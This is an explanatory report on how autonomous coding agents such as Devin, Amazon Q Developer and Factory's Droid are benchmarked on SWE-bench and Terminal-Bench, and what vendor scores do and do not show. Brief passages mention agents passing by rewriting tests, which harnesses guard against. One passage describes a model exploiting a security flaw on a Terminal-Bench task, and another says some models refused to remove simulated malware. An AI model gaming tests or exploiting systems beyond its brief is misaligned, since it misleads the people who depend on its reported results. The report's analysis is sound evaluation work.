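# Autonomous AI coding agents: how Devin, Amazon Q Developer, Factory and others are evaluated, and what their benchmark scores show

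## What a coding agent is and how a benchmark tests one

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps without a person guiding each one. The user describes a task in ordinary language, often by pointing to a bug report, and later receives a pull request, which is a proposed code change that somebody reviews before it is added to the project. Cognition, Amazon, Factory and several other companies sell such agents and support their claims with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of software tasks with automatic marking.

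### Completion, chat and agents

AI came to programming in stages, which Marc Brooker, a vice president at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), described in a keynote on 30 November 2026, according to *AWS连甩AI开发新品* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The first was code completion, in which the tool suggests the next few lines and the programmer accepts them or keeps typing. Chat assistants came next and could write a whole function on request. Coding agents then put the model in a loop, in which it acts, gets the result and acts again. In Brooker's last stage, a developer runs several of these loops at once.

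A person using a chat assistant pastes the suggested code into the project, runs it, and copies any error message back into the chat. A coding agent runs the code and responds to the errors itself. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. A user's bug report included a suggested fix that was slightly wrong. Cognition's agent, Devin, followed the suggestion exactly and wrote a line that used a variable before it was defined. Devin then ran the tests, got errors, corrected the line, and ran the tests again before finishing.

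The harness, sometimes called a scaffold, is everything around the model in such a system: the prompts, tools, memory, limits and retry rules. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents the research group's own tests of models, describes a very simple harness. The model receives a description of the task and can use a command line, a file editor and a tool that applies edits. At each step, the model picks one action, and the harness carries it out. The harness then adds the output to the conversation, reports how many tokens the model has left (the word fragments that models read and write), and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model submits its work or exceeds its limit.

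The choice of harness can greatly change a score. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that on one set of 300 tasks, GPT-4 solved 2.7% in an early harness that looked up relevant text and passed it to the model, and 28.3% in a more elaborate one named CodeR. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the tenfold gap doesn't describe current systems, but it shows that a score depends on both the model and the harness. Changing the model inside a fixed product matters too. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer story and therefore not a neutral source, Cognition's Silas Alberti recalls that internal use of Devin tripled in late 2024 when the team started using Claude 3.6 Sonnet in it.

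A harness can also run on another company's model. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A product name therefore identifies at most the harness, and knowing the model isn't enough to tell which harness was used.

### The products in December 2026

Devin is the oldest of the well-known agents. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) described it at its launch in March 2024 as an agent with a command shell, a code editor and a browser on its own isolated computer. According to Cognition's *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer*, Devin now runs in the cloud or on the customer's machine, starts Windows, Mac and Linux virtual machines to test what it has built, and splits large jobs among parallel agents. *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (Shao, 2026)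 reported the latest addition in November 2026, a managing agent that assigns work to teams of Devins over days or weeks. Citigroup's chief executive says 14,000 of the bank's engineers use Devin.

Cognition trains some of its own models, including SWE-1.7, released in July 2026, and Devin combines these with models from outside laboratories. Factory's agent, Droid, relies more heavily on outside models. Factory says developers can use Droid through a command-line program, desktop and web apps, Slack, or the task trackers Jira and Linear. Factory's *Available Models* lists several dozen entries from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Customers can also let a router choose the model. Factory says the router sends routine steps to cheaper models and harder work to stronger ones, so one job may use several models.

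Amazon is replacing Amazon Q Developer, so old benchmark scores for it are for a product that new customers can no longer buy. Q Developer is mainly a plugin for code editors such as VS Code and the JetBrains family. AWS closed it to new sign-ups on 15 May 2026 and will end support for the plugins and paid subscriptions on 30 April 2027, according to AWS's *Amazon Q Developer end-of-support announcement*. Until then, existing subscribers keep access and can add colleagues. The Amazon Q features in AWS's web console and the chat apps for Slack and Microsoft Teams will continue. AWS withdrew Claude Opus 4.6 from Q Developer's paid tier on 29 May 2026 but kept Opus 4.5, and it reserved newer models for the successor.

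The successor is Kiro, an editor and command-line tool. The developer first writes structured requirements, and Kiro plans, writes and checks the code against them. Kiro offers two dozen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and several makers of open-weight models, but none from Amazon. It can also pick a model for each task automatically. Wheatley (2026), in *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools*, reported that at the end of November 2026 AWS announced it was adding shared workspaces to Kiro, in which agents learn from one another's mistakes.

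The model makers sell agents as well. Anthropic has Claude Code and OpenAI has Codex, each built mainly for its maker's own models. In 2026 both companies added always-on assistants, Duet at Anthropic and Dots at OpenAI, that can hand programming work to these agents. Shao explains that this puts Cognition in an awkward position, because the laboratories are both its suppliers and its competitors. A better Claude makes Devin better, but it also gives customers a reason to use Claude Code instead. Factory, which rents models from the same laboratories, presumably faces much the same problem. A new model can therefore raise the benchmark scores of Devin, Droid, Kiro and Claude Code within the same week, even if none of the four companies has improved its harness.

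### One SWE-bench task from start to verdict

Most of the scores that vendors quote come from SWE-bench or a benchmark derived from it. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from the public history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site that hosts much open-source software. Users report bugs or request features there by opening an "issue", and developers respond by proposing code changes in a "pull request". The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix, and kept only the cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

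SWE-bench predates the agents it now measures. In the 2023 experiments, a search program selected files that looked relevant, and the model had to write its fix from those files in one go. Under one common setting, the search found none of the files that the human developer had edited for almost half of the tasks. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Agents, by contrast, can look for the right files themselves.

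A task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, shows how a run works today. OpenAI uses it as an example of a good task.

1. **The issue.** A user reports that a function named `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, because the code refers to a variable that has no value yet. The agent gets this text as its assignment. SWE-bench issues average 195 words.

2. **The repository.** The agent also gets a copy of the project's code as it stood just before the human fix. Across SWE-bench the average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, leaving tests aside. The person running the benchmark has to strip later history from the copy, since the human fix is in there.

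3. **The agent's change.** The agent searches the code, reproduces the crash if it can, and edits files. Nobody answers questions. Cognition allowed Devin 45 minutes per task in 2024, whereas Epoch AI limits tokens.

4. **The patch.** When the agent stops, the harness compares the edited files with the originals and saves the difference as a patch. In Cognition's set-up the harness first restored the project's test files, so that an agent could not pass by rewriting the tests.

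5. **The verdict.** The grader applies the patch to a clean copy, adds the tests that came with the human fix, and runs them. The agent has never seen these hidden tests.

Some of the hidden tests fail before the fix and must pass after it. For `kernS`, one such test checks that the function now returns `2*x/(x-1)` instead of crashing. About 60% of SWE-bench tasks have exactly one test of this kind, so it alone determines whether the bug counts as fixed. Other tests passed before the fix and must still pass afterward, which helps catch changes that break something else. The median task has 51 of these regression tests.

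The human fix is the reference solution. The agent's fix doesn't have to resemble it, because grading depends only on whether the agent's fix passes the tests. A later section therefore covers whether the tests correctly separate working fixes from faulty ones.

The score for the whole benchmark is the resolve rate. Number the tasks from 1 to N. Let r(i) equal 1 if, with the agent's patch in place, task i passes every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test, and let it equal 0 otherwise. Then:

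resolve rate = [r(1) + r(2) + … + r(N)] / N × 100%

Published rates are normally based on one attempt per task, which researchers write as pass@1. The number of tasks, N, can vary between evaluators using the same benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but Epoch AI runs only 484 because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines. It estimates that leaving them out hardly changes the result. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5.

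Since r(i) is 0 or 1, an agent receives no credit for getting most of a task right. Cognition's 2024 report describes an example, scikit-learn task 10774, which asked for an extra return option on all the functions that load the library's sample datasets. Devin added the option in four of the loader files, including one that the human developer had chosen to leave alone, but missed two others, `lfw.py` and `rcv1.py`. The tests for those two failed, so the task counted as unsolved.

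In the same document, Cognition reported another failure, on a SymPy task about comparing rounded numbers. Devin edited the wrong class and changed one comparison operator where the fix needed four. A developer would have preferred the scikit-learn patch, which needed the same edit in two more files, but both patches score zero. This rule avoids arguments about partial credit, but it hides how close each failure came, so readers who want to know that have to read the patches.

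### The benchmarks side by side

The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks and is slow and expensive to run, so its makers also published SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 bug fixes that are more self-contained. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that 93 professional developers had screened for unclear issues and unfair tests. The annotators judged that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced developer less than 15 minutes, and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

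Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, set out to create harder tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) excludes changes under ten lines, covers four programming languages, and draws some of its tasks from private code bought from startups. It also gives the agent more information, including a list of written requirements for each task and any specific function names the tests expect.

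Terminal-Bench, by Merrill and colleagues, uses tasks written by hand rather than taken from GitHub issues. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four parts to each task: an instruction, a container (a sealed-off software environment to work in), a test suite that checks whether the job is done, and a worked solution. An agent might have to compile a program, train a small model or repair a broken configuration. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) counts 16 categories of task. Some of them, such as data science and games, are very different from fixing bugs. The table covers version 2.0, but a later version exists.

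| Benchmark | Origin | Tasks | Languages | Type of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (Full) | Jimenez and colleagues, 2023 | 2,294 | Python | GitHub issues from 12 projects |
| SWE-bench Lite | Same team, selection from Full | 300 | Python | Self-contained bug fixes |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI with the SWE-bench team, 2024 | 500 | Python | Issues from Full that passed human screening |
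| SWE-Bench Pro | Deng and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025 | 731 public, plus 276 commercial and 858 held out | Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Go | Larger fixes and features, with written requirements |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Merrill and colleagues, 2026 | 89 | No fixed language; the agent types shell commands | Whole jobs in a terminal |

Comparing percentages from different benchmarks is not very informative. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from the first half of 2026, scored 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 69.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, according to figures reproduced in Kaviani's *Opus 4.7 is now available in Kiro*. Two vendors using this model could accurately report scores 23 points apart if they chose different benchmarks.

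No standard discount or other formula can convert a score on one benchmark into a score on another, because the order of two models can change between benchmarks. In the same set of figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scores lower than Opus 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro (57.7% to 64.3%) but higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (75.1% to 69.4%). Different harnesses may account for some of that.

Part of the difference is the size of the tasks. Reference solutions change an average of 33 lines in 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench and 107 lines in 4.1 files in SWE-Bench Pro. Deng and colleagues counted 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified that need only one or two lines changed. The choice of projects matters too. According to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 of the 2,294 tasks in Full and 231 of the 500 in Verified. An agent that handles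 Django well therefore has an advantage on nearly half of Verified. SWE-Bench Pro takes no more than 100 tasks from any one project.

Screening a benchmark's tasks can also raise an agent's score without the agent getting better at programming. In August 2024, OpenAI ran GPT-4o in the same harness on SWE-bench Full and its screened subset, Verified, and the model solved 16% of Full and 33.2% of Verified. OpenAI attributed the difference largely to the removal of nearly impossible tasks, and partly to an easier mix of tasks in Verified.

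Scores also depend on how much the agent is told in advance. When Deng and colleagues removed the written requirements and function names, the share of tasks GPT-5 solved on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They argue that this was mostly because correct solutions no longer matched what the tests checked for. Ordinary bug reports seldom include these details, so a high score on SWE-Bench Pro is stronger evidence that an agent can carry out a detailed specification than that it can handle a vague request.

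A SWE-Bench Pro score depends on which part of the benchmark was used and how much the agent could spend. In September 2025, GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks, or 25.9% when the researchers limited spending to two dollars. It solved 15.7% of the commercial tasks, which come from code that outsiders cannot read. Vendors need to state which part of the benchmark their scores come from. It will nearly always be the public part, because Scale AI keeps the other two private.

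Public leaderboards give buyers limited help with these questions. For its February 2026 update, the SWE-bench team ran every model in one small harness with one prompt. Willison notes that this makes for a fair comparison of models but doesn't measure the quality of different harnesses. *No More, No Less* (2026) also used a single harness, on Terminal-Bench, to isolate the effect of the model. A customer choosing between Devin, Droid and Kiro, which can all run Claude, mostly wants to compare harnesses running the same model.

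## What Cognition, Amazon and Factory have claimed

All three companies promoted a coding agent with a benchmark score in 2024, and Amazon and Factory published new scores in 2025. These scores are not a sound basis for choosing a product in December 2026, because the models behind them are long out of date and Amazon no longer sells Q Developer to new customers. The announcements still show how each company tests its own product and describes the results.

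### Devin, March 2024

Cognition introduced Devin on 12 March 2024. Wu wrote that it had resolved 13.86% of SWE-bench issues, against a previous best of 1.96%, or 4.80% for models that were told which files to edit. Wu noted that the test covered a random quarter of the benchmark. Three days later Cognition published the count, 79 of 570 tasks. It said Devin started with the Python environment already set up, got no list of files and no help during the run, and had to finish within 45 minutes.

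Both comparison figures are Claude 2's scores from the 2023 SWE-bench experiments, in which it was not working as an agent. It scored 1.96% when a search program picked the files and 4.80% when the researchers gave it the files that needed editing.

Cognition wrote that neither setting was "strictly comparable" to Devin's, and it used the higher set of baselines in its chart. Devin's score was a little under three times Claude 2's 4.80%, even though Devin had to find the right files on its own and Claude 2 did not. But the launch post led with the 1.96% baseline, which makes the gap look sevenfold.

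A bigger problem is that Cognition did not name the model or models inside Devin. Part of the gain must come from the loop of acting and checking, but part may come from using a stronger model than Claude 2. Running Devin's model without tools, or Claude 2 inside Devin, would have separated the two effects, but Cognition reported neither test. It said that 72% of successful runs took more than ten minutes and took this as a sign that repeated attempts helped, but this is weak evidence because it gave no times for the failed runs.

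In a second experiment, Cognition gave Devin the hidden tests along with the issue, on 100 sampled tasks, and the success rate rose to 23%. Cognition said that this figure was not comparable with other SWE-bench results, because the agent could see what the grader would check. It defended the experiment as realistic, since developers often write a test first and then the code to pass it. The test for one newly solved task, from Django, required an error message with exact wording that nobody could have guessed from the issue. So some of the improvement came from information that the ordinary benchmark withholds, rather than from better debugging.

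Cognition published Devin's code edits and the grading program it had adapted, so outsiders could rerun the grading. It left Devin connected to the internet, which was less safe than cutting the connection because Devin could have looked up the human fix. To guard against this, Cognition deleted the project's later history and the link back to GitHub, then checked the successful runs by hand for signs that Devin had found the fix some other way.

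### The Upwork video

At the launch, Cognition also said that Devin "has even completed real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelancers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs* quotes the announcement. The accompanying video showed Devin writing and debugging code to run a computer vision model, then compiling a report on the output.

In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the client's job posting. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* reproduced the posting. The client wanted to use the models in a particular code repository and asked for detailed instructions for doing so on a rented AWS server, along with an estimate. Cognition gave Devin only the first part of the request and told it to "figure it out", so Devin produced code and a report instead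 of the instructions.

Brown had further objections, which a commenter on the forum Hacker News summarised point by point:

- The repository's own instructions still worked after a one-line change, so the job needed almost no new code.
- Devin spent part of the video fixing errors in files that did not exist in the repository. Devin had apparently created those files itself.
- Timestamps in the video showed the work stretching over many hours and into the next day. Brown did what the client had asked in about half an hour.

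In remarks quoted by Tangermann in *The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks*, Brown called Devin's work "kind of impressive" but objected to Cognition's statement that viewers would watch Devin get paid for doing work, which Brown called "just a lie". Some people on Hacker News partly defended Cognition. One argued that the false statement was only in the description posted with the video, not in the video itself. Another thought an agent that took a day to do an hour's task could still be worth having because it would cost so much less than an engineer. Others replied that somebody would still have to review the code.

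The central criticism holds up, and it is easy to check by comparing the client's request with what Devin received. A demonstration in which the vendor chooses the job and rewrites the request is weak evidence of how an agent would do with a real client. The criticism doesn't affect the 13.86% score, which came from a separate test with published outputs.

Cognition does not seem to have published a reply to these points, and commenters remarked on its silence at the time. Much later, Wu discussed launching Devin and handling criticism in a chapter of about six minutes in an interview listed in Metacast's *Scott Wu, Cognition* (2026).

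### Amazon Q Developer, 2024 and 2025

AWS made Amazon Q generally available in spring 2024 and claimed the highest scores of any software development assistant then available, with 13.82% on SWE-bench Full (317 of 2,294 tasks) and 20.33% on SWE-bench Lite (61 of 300). Another copy of the announcement, on the German finance site wallstreet-online, gives 13.4% and 20.5%. The 20.5% can't come from a single run on all 300 Lite tasks, since it would mean solving 61.5 of them. AWS presumably corrected the numbers afterwards, and it used 13.82% and 20.33% from then on.

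Devin's published score was slightly higher, at 13.86%, though AWS could still defend its claim because Devin had a waiting list and so was arguably not "available". The two scores are not a sound basis for ranking the agents, because they cover different tasks and a difference of 0.04 points would be meaningless even on the same tasks. Devin's quarter of the benchmark may also have been a little easier than the whole. Factory's agent later scored 21.75% on a 25% subset, which Factory used to compare it with Devin, and 19.27% on the full set. If Devin's score had fallen in the same proportion, it would have been about 12%, though this is a rough guess.

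The first Q Developer agent followed a fixed sequence. It built a structured outline of the code, retrieved the files that looked relevant, made a plan and rewrote sections of code. AWS explained in *Reimagining software development with the Amazon Q Developer Agent* (2024) that it had the model rewrite the code directly because models were better at that than at writing a patch. An ordinary program then compared the old and new versions to produce the patch. The agent checked the syntax of its code before handing it over. According to AWS News Feed's 2024 digest of that post, AWS also warned that public benchmarks can suffer from leaked answers and use oversimplified measures of success.

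AWS described its agent as top of the leaderboard "as of May 2024". On 18 June, less than two months after Amazon's launch, Factory reported a higher score of 19.27% on the full benchmark.

AWS released a redesigned agent in September 2024. AWS's *Reinventing the Amazon Q Developer agent for software development* reported that it scored 19.75% on SWE-bench Full and 38.8% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 13.82% and 25.6% for the earlier version. The earlier version dates from May 2024, and its 25.6% score is often given the same date, but OpenAI did not release SWE-bench Verified until August, so AWS must have calculated that score later.

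For the new agent, AWS built a text-only equivalent of a code editor, called textcode, in which the model could open and close files, select passages, find and replace code, and undo its changes. After each action, the harness added the result to the prompt and the model chose what to do next. Other logic kept the agent from getting stuck in unproductive loops. AWS credited the improvement to both the new tools and recent progress in the underlying models, but it did not name the models, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 13-point rise on Verified came from Amazon's own engineering.

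AWS put this lead at four weeks but did not specify whether it was on the Full or the Verified leaderboard, or whether it had already ended. On Full, which has 2,294 tasks, AWS's score was 11 tasks higher than the one Factory had published in June.

By then the SWE-bench leaderboard had begun to require trajectories, which are logs of the steps an agent took on each task, and AWS published them for the September agent. This was an improvement on the spring, because a trajectory lets readers see how the agent reached its answer as well as the patch it produced.

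Amazon made the next claim in December 2024 at re:Invent, its annual cloud conference. In the press release, AWS vice president Deepak Singh said Q Developer's agents "currently top the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard" for accuracy. The release gave no score or date for the ranking. It is unclear how long the lead lasted, but it was over by the following spring, when AWS no longer claimed first place.

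AWS's *Amazon Q Developer releases state of the art agent for feature development* (21 April 2025) reported 66% on SWE-bench Verified and described this as "among the top ranking". AWS claimed the best result only on SWT-Bench Verified, with 49%. SWT-Bench measures how well an agent writes tests. Given a bug report and the project's code, the agent must write tests that fail on the faulty code and pass once the human-written fix is applied. AWS did not report how long it held that lead.

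The two April scores measure different skills, so the gap between 66% and 49% doesn't show that Q Developer was worse at writing tests than at fixing bugs. The 66% is also hard to interpret because the new agent could write several candidate solutions to a problem and select the most promising. AWS did not disclose how many candidates the agent wrote for each benchmark task or what they cost to produce. It presented this feature as part of the product, so customers may have got the same benefit.

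### Factory's Droid, 2024 and 2025

Factory published much more about its method than Amazon did. Factory's *Code Droid* (18 June 2024) reported scores of 19.27% on SWE-bench Full and 31.67% on Lite. The agent, then called Code Droid, received only the issue text and ran without human help. Factory cut off its internet access so it could not look up the fix. Before the test, Factory built a map of each project's code, which the agent used to find relevant passages.

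The 31.67% is a first-attempt score, or pass@1. The rate rose to 37.67% with two attempts per task and to 42.67% with six, meaning that at least one of the six attempts passed the hidden tests on 128 of the 300 tasks. Customers have no hidden tests to pick out the right attempt, so the pass@1 figure is closer to what they would have got.

Factory disclosed that its agent produced up to three patches per task, checked them against existing tests and tests it had written itself, and submitted the best. It used both Anthropic and OpenAI models to make the patches more varied. This is legitimate because the agent chose without seeing the hidden tests, but it means that Factory's pass@1 score can reflect a choice among several patches. Generating several patches also takes more time and tokens, and Factory set no limit on either. A single patch usually took between 5 and 20 minutes, and in one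 case 136 minutes. The average patch used just under 2 million tokens, and some used as many as 13 million. Devin had to finish each task within 45 minutes, which is another reason the comparison between the two is uneven.

Factory's agent scored 21.75% on the 25% subset, compared with 13.86% for Devin and 18.9% for Aider, another coding agent, using GPT-4o. Factory recommended against relying on that result alone, because the subset had a different mix of problems and might inflate the scores of agents tested on it.

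Factory also checked for signs that the agent had copied the human-written reference solution. The agent's patch was identical to it in 39 cases, which is 1.7% of all tasks but about one in eleven of those it solved. Looser matching, which ignored comments and spacing and allowed small differences, found 80 similar patches. Factory reviewed the close matches by hand and concluded that most were either obvious fixes or spelled out in the issue. None of the exact matches added more than three lines. Factory acknowledged that training on the same projects may have helped the models with a few changes.

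Factory's analysis of its agent's failures on Lite is more informative than the headline score. In 8% of tasks the agent never looked at the file that needed changing. In another 8% it looked at the file but did not rank it among the five most important, and in 6% it ranked the file highly but did not edit it. These categories account for 22 of the 68% of tasks the agent failed, so in roughly 46% of all tasks it found the right file but wrote a fix that didn't work. By mid-2024, most of this agent's failures came from writing the fix rather than locating the bug.

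Factory said public benchmarks missed much of what its customers needed, because SWE-bench consists almost entirely of debugging. It described a private benchmark named Crucible, which also covers code migration, refactoring, documentation and code review. Factory's report did not include any Crucible results, and outsiders cannot check results on a private benchmark.

Fifteen months later Factory claimed first place on Terminal-Bench. Singhal, Tchourakov and colleagues (2025) reported in *Droid* that their agent scored 58.75% with Claude Opus 4.1 on Core v0.1.1, an 80-task version of the benchmark. They ran every task five times with each model and submitted all the runs rather than only the best. Droid also scored 52.5% with GPT-5 and 50.5% with Claude Sonnet 4, which gave it three of the top five places. Factory argued that Droid beat rival agents running the same models, a comparison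 that the next section examines.

Singhal and colleagues explained some of the engineering behind the score. Terminal-Bench has tight time limits, so they told the model how long its slower commands had taken and set short default timeouts so that it would quickly give up on commands that hung. Each session started with information about the computer that the agent would otherwise have had to look up. Droid could also leave a server running after it finished, which some of the tests require. Most of this would also help customers, though they are less likely to mind a task taking an extra ten minutes.

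Two of the tasks show why the highest-scoring model may not be the best choice for everyday work. One appeared to ask the agent to read passwords from a server's settings, but the intended solution was to exploit a known security flaw. Opus 4.1 did this reliably, while other models usually didn't try. The other task required the agent to remove simulated malware that kept breaking a network connection. Other models sometimes missed the malware and sometimes refused to remove it. Singhal and colleagues considered GPT-5's reluctance to take risks valuable in most real work. They recommended the GPT-5 models for most uses because they cost much less, although Droid had scored six points lower with GPT-5.

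### What the three report in 2026

Droid led the benchmark in 2025 but not its next version. Codesota's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, which copies results from the official leaderboard, lists Droid seventh in 2026, with a score of 77.3% using OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The increase from 58.75% in 2025 doesn't measure Droid's progress, because both the tasks and the model had changed.

As of July 2026, none of the three vendors was on the official leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, the next version. A member of the Terminal-Bench team ran and verified the results there. The 13 entries used four harnesses: OpenAI's Codex CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, and Terminus 2, which the Terminal-Bench team built. Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 was first at 83.4%, ahead of Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 at 83.1%.

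The SWE-bench team's February 2026 update could not rank Devin, Droid or Kiro either, because it used a single harness. In *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), from the independent testing company Vals AI, Claude Opus 5.5 was first on 1 October with 87.64%, and the top three entries all ran in the same harness, Terminus 2. When the Terminal-Bench team launched version 3.0, with 74 harder tasks, it published a chart of results for Codex, Claude Code and Cursor's command-line agent. The best score was about 34%.

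Most of the people who run these lists want to compare models, and somebody has to pay for every run, so a product's absence is not evidence that it is bad. But it does make it hard for buyers to find an independent, current score for Devin, Droid or Kiro. Scores for the models these products use are easier to find. The Opus 4.7 figures in Kaviani's post about Kiro, for example, are scores for the model, not for Kiro.

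Cognition now puts more weight on other kinds of evidence. In *Research*, an overview of its work on models, the company says it wants them to be "reliable in real workflows, not just impressive in isolated benchmarks". Its 2026 funding announcement, *More Devins in More Places*, cites customers, including the Brazilian bank Itaú, which it says uses Devin to fix 70% of its security vulnerabilities automatically. Cognition also says it tests models on more than 100 categories of software work to decide which to use for each.

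But in June 2026 Cognition released its own benchmark, FrontierCode, which it describes in *Introducing FrontierCode*. LLM Reference's *SWE-2* lists a score of 50.0 on it for Cognition's SWE-2 model running in Devin. Cognition wrote the benchmark, trained the model, built the harness and ran the test. A later section discusses what FrontierCode measures.

### What each announcement disclosed

In the table, "not stated" means the company's announcement of the score omitted the detail. Amazon did not name a model in any of its four announcements. Factory's 2025 announcement is the only one that matches a score to a specific model, and Factory's 2024 report is the only one that rules out internet access. The logs from Amazon's later leaderboard entries may well be public, since the leaderboard had started requiring them, but AWS mentioned logs only in September 2024.

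| Claim | Benchmark and subset | Attempts | Model | Time limit | Internet access | Published outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin, March 2024: 13.86% | SWE-bench, random 570 of 2,294 tasks | Not stated | Not named | 45 minutes | Not cut off; successful runs checked by hand | Code edits and grading program |
| Devin given the tests, March 2024: 23% | SWE-bench, 100 sampled tasks | Not stated | Not named | Not stated separately | Not stated separately | Not stated separately |
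| Q Developer, spring 2024: 13.82% and 20.33% | SWE-bench Full and Lite | Not stated | Not named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Droid, June 2024: 19.27% and 31.67% | SWE-bench Full and Lite | pass@1, choosing from up to three patches; also pass@2 and pass@6 on Lite | Mix of Anthropic and OpenAI models, versions not given | None | Cut off | Not stated |
| Q Developer, September 2024: 19.75% and 38.8% | SWE-bench Full and Verified | Not stated | Not named | Not stated | Not stated | Trajectories |
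| Q Developer, December 2024: first place, no score | SWE-bench Verified | Not stated | Not named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Q Developer, April 2025: 66% and 49% | SWE-bench Verified and SWT-Bench Verified | Agent can write several candidates and select one; number not stated | Not named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Droid, September 2025: 58.75% | Terminal-Bench Core v0.1.1, 80 tasks | Five runs, all submitted | Claude Opus 4.1 | Set by the benchmark for each task | Not stated | All runs submitted to the leaderboard |

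## Finding out what system produced the score

A benchmark score measures a whole system, including the model, the harness around it, the time and tokens it could use, and the machine it ran on. Changing any of these can change the score. *Position* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of coding benchmarks, recommends that leaderboards require the model, the harness version, the environment and the dataset version with every submission. Few vendors volunteer all these details, so readers usually have to search the announcement for each one.

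| Part | What the vendor should state | Example of a usable statement |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and reasoning setting | Claude Opus 4.1, no extended thinking |
| Harness | Product, release number, and which tools were on or off | Claude Code 2.1.280, web search off |
| Budget | Time and token limits, and how many solutions the agent wrote per task | 45 minutes, one solution |
| Machine | Memory and processors, and what happens when a task exceeds them | 4 GB guaranteed, stopped at 12 GB |
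| Benchmark | Version and subset | Terminal-Bench 2.1, all 89 tasks |

### Factory's same-model comparison

The September 2025 announcement that Droid ranked first on Terminal-Bench also compared harnesses running the same family of models. With Claude Opus, Droid scored 58.8% and Anthropic's Claude Code scored 43.2%. With GPT-5, Droid scored 52.5% and OpenAI's Codex CLI scored 42.8%. With Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model than Opus, Droid scored 50.5%, which was still higher than Claude Code's score with Opus. Singhal and colleagues concluded that the right harness can improve results more than the choice of model.

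On this benchmark, the harness does seem to matter more than the model. Switching Droid from Opus to Sonnet lowered its score by 8 points, while the gap between Droid and Claude Code on Opus was nearly 16 points, or 12 to 13 of the 80 tasks. Singhal and colleagues also gave plausible reasons why a harness could matter this much. One company's models edit files best with find-and-replace commands and another's with a particular patch format, so Droid adapts its tools to the model. They also found that complicated tool definitions caused many failed tool calls, and they cut the tools back to the essentials.

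But Factory sells one of the agents in the comparison, and some details are missing. Singhal and colleagues gave the version and reasoning setting of each model in Droid, but for Claude Code they wrote only "Opus". If that was the older Opus 4 and not Opus 4.1, some of the gap came from the difference in models. They described their method only for the Droid runs. The scores for rival harnesses appear to come from the public leaderboard, so they may be months older and from earlier releases.

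A score also depends on the adapter that connects the harness to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. Factory wrote a custom adapter for Droid, which is normal practice, but a vendor has much more reason to get its own adapter right than to check a competitor's.

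Factory also said that tuning Droid for the tight time limits was key to completing many of the tasks. Some of Droid's lead over Claude Code may therefore come from finishing sooner rather than from solving problems that Claude Code could not.

### How time limits create a harness gap

In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues at Stanford and Cornell later tested that possibility with other harnesses. They first audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, some of which had more than one. In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. In 12, something outside the task, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since release. In 8, the machine or its limits were inadequate. The repaired benchmark is Terminal-Bench 2.1.

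They ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both version 2.0 and version 2.1. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12 points, while the two weakest agents scored lower on 2.1. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs did little for agents that could rarely solve such tasks. The ranking barely changed. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.958, and no combination moved more than three places. A 2.0 score is therefore a fair guide to an agent's rough rank, but it should not be charted alongside 2.1 scores.

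Buchanan and colleagues also ran OpenAI's models in two harnesses, Codex CLI and the plainer Terminus 2, and reported the results at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Moving from Codex CLI to Terminus 2 lowered accuracy by about 20 points for GPT-5.4 and by 29.9 points for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. Taken alone, these gaps would be even better evidence for Factory's conclusion than Factory's own results.

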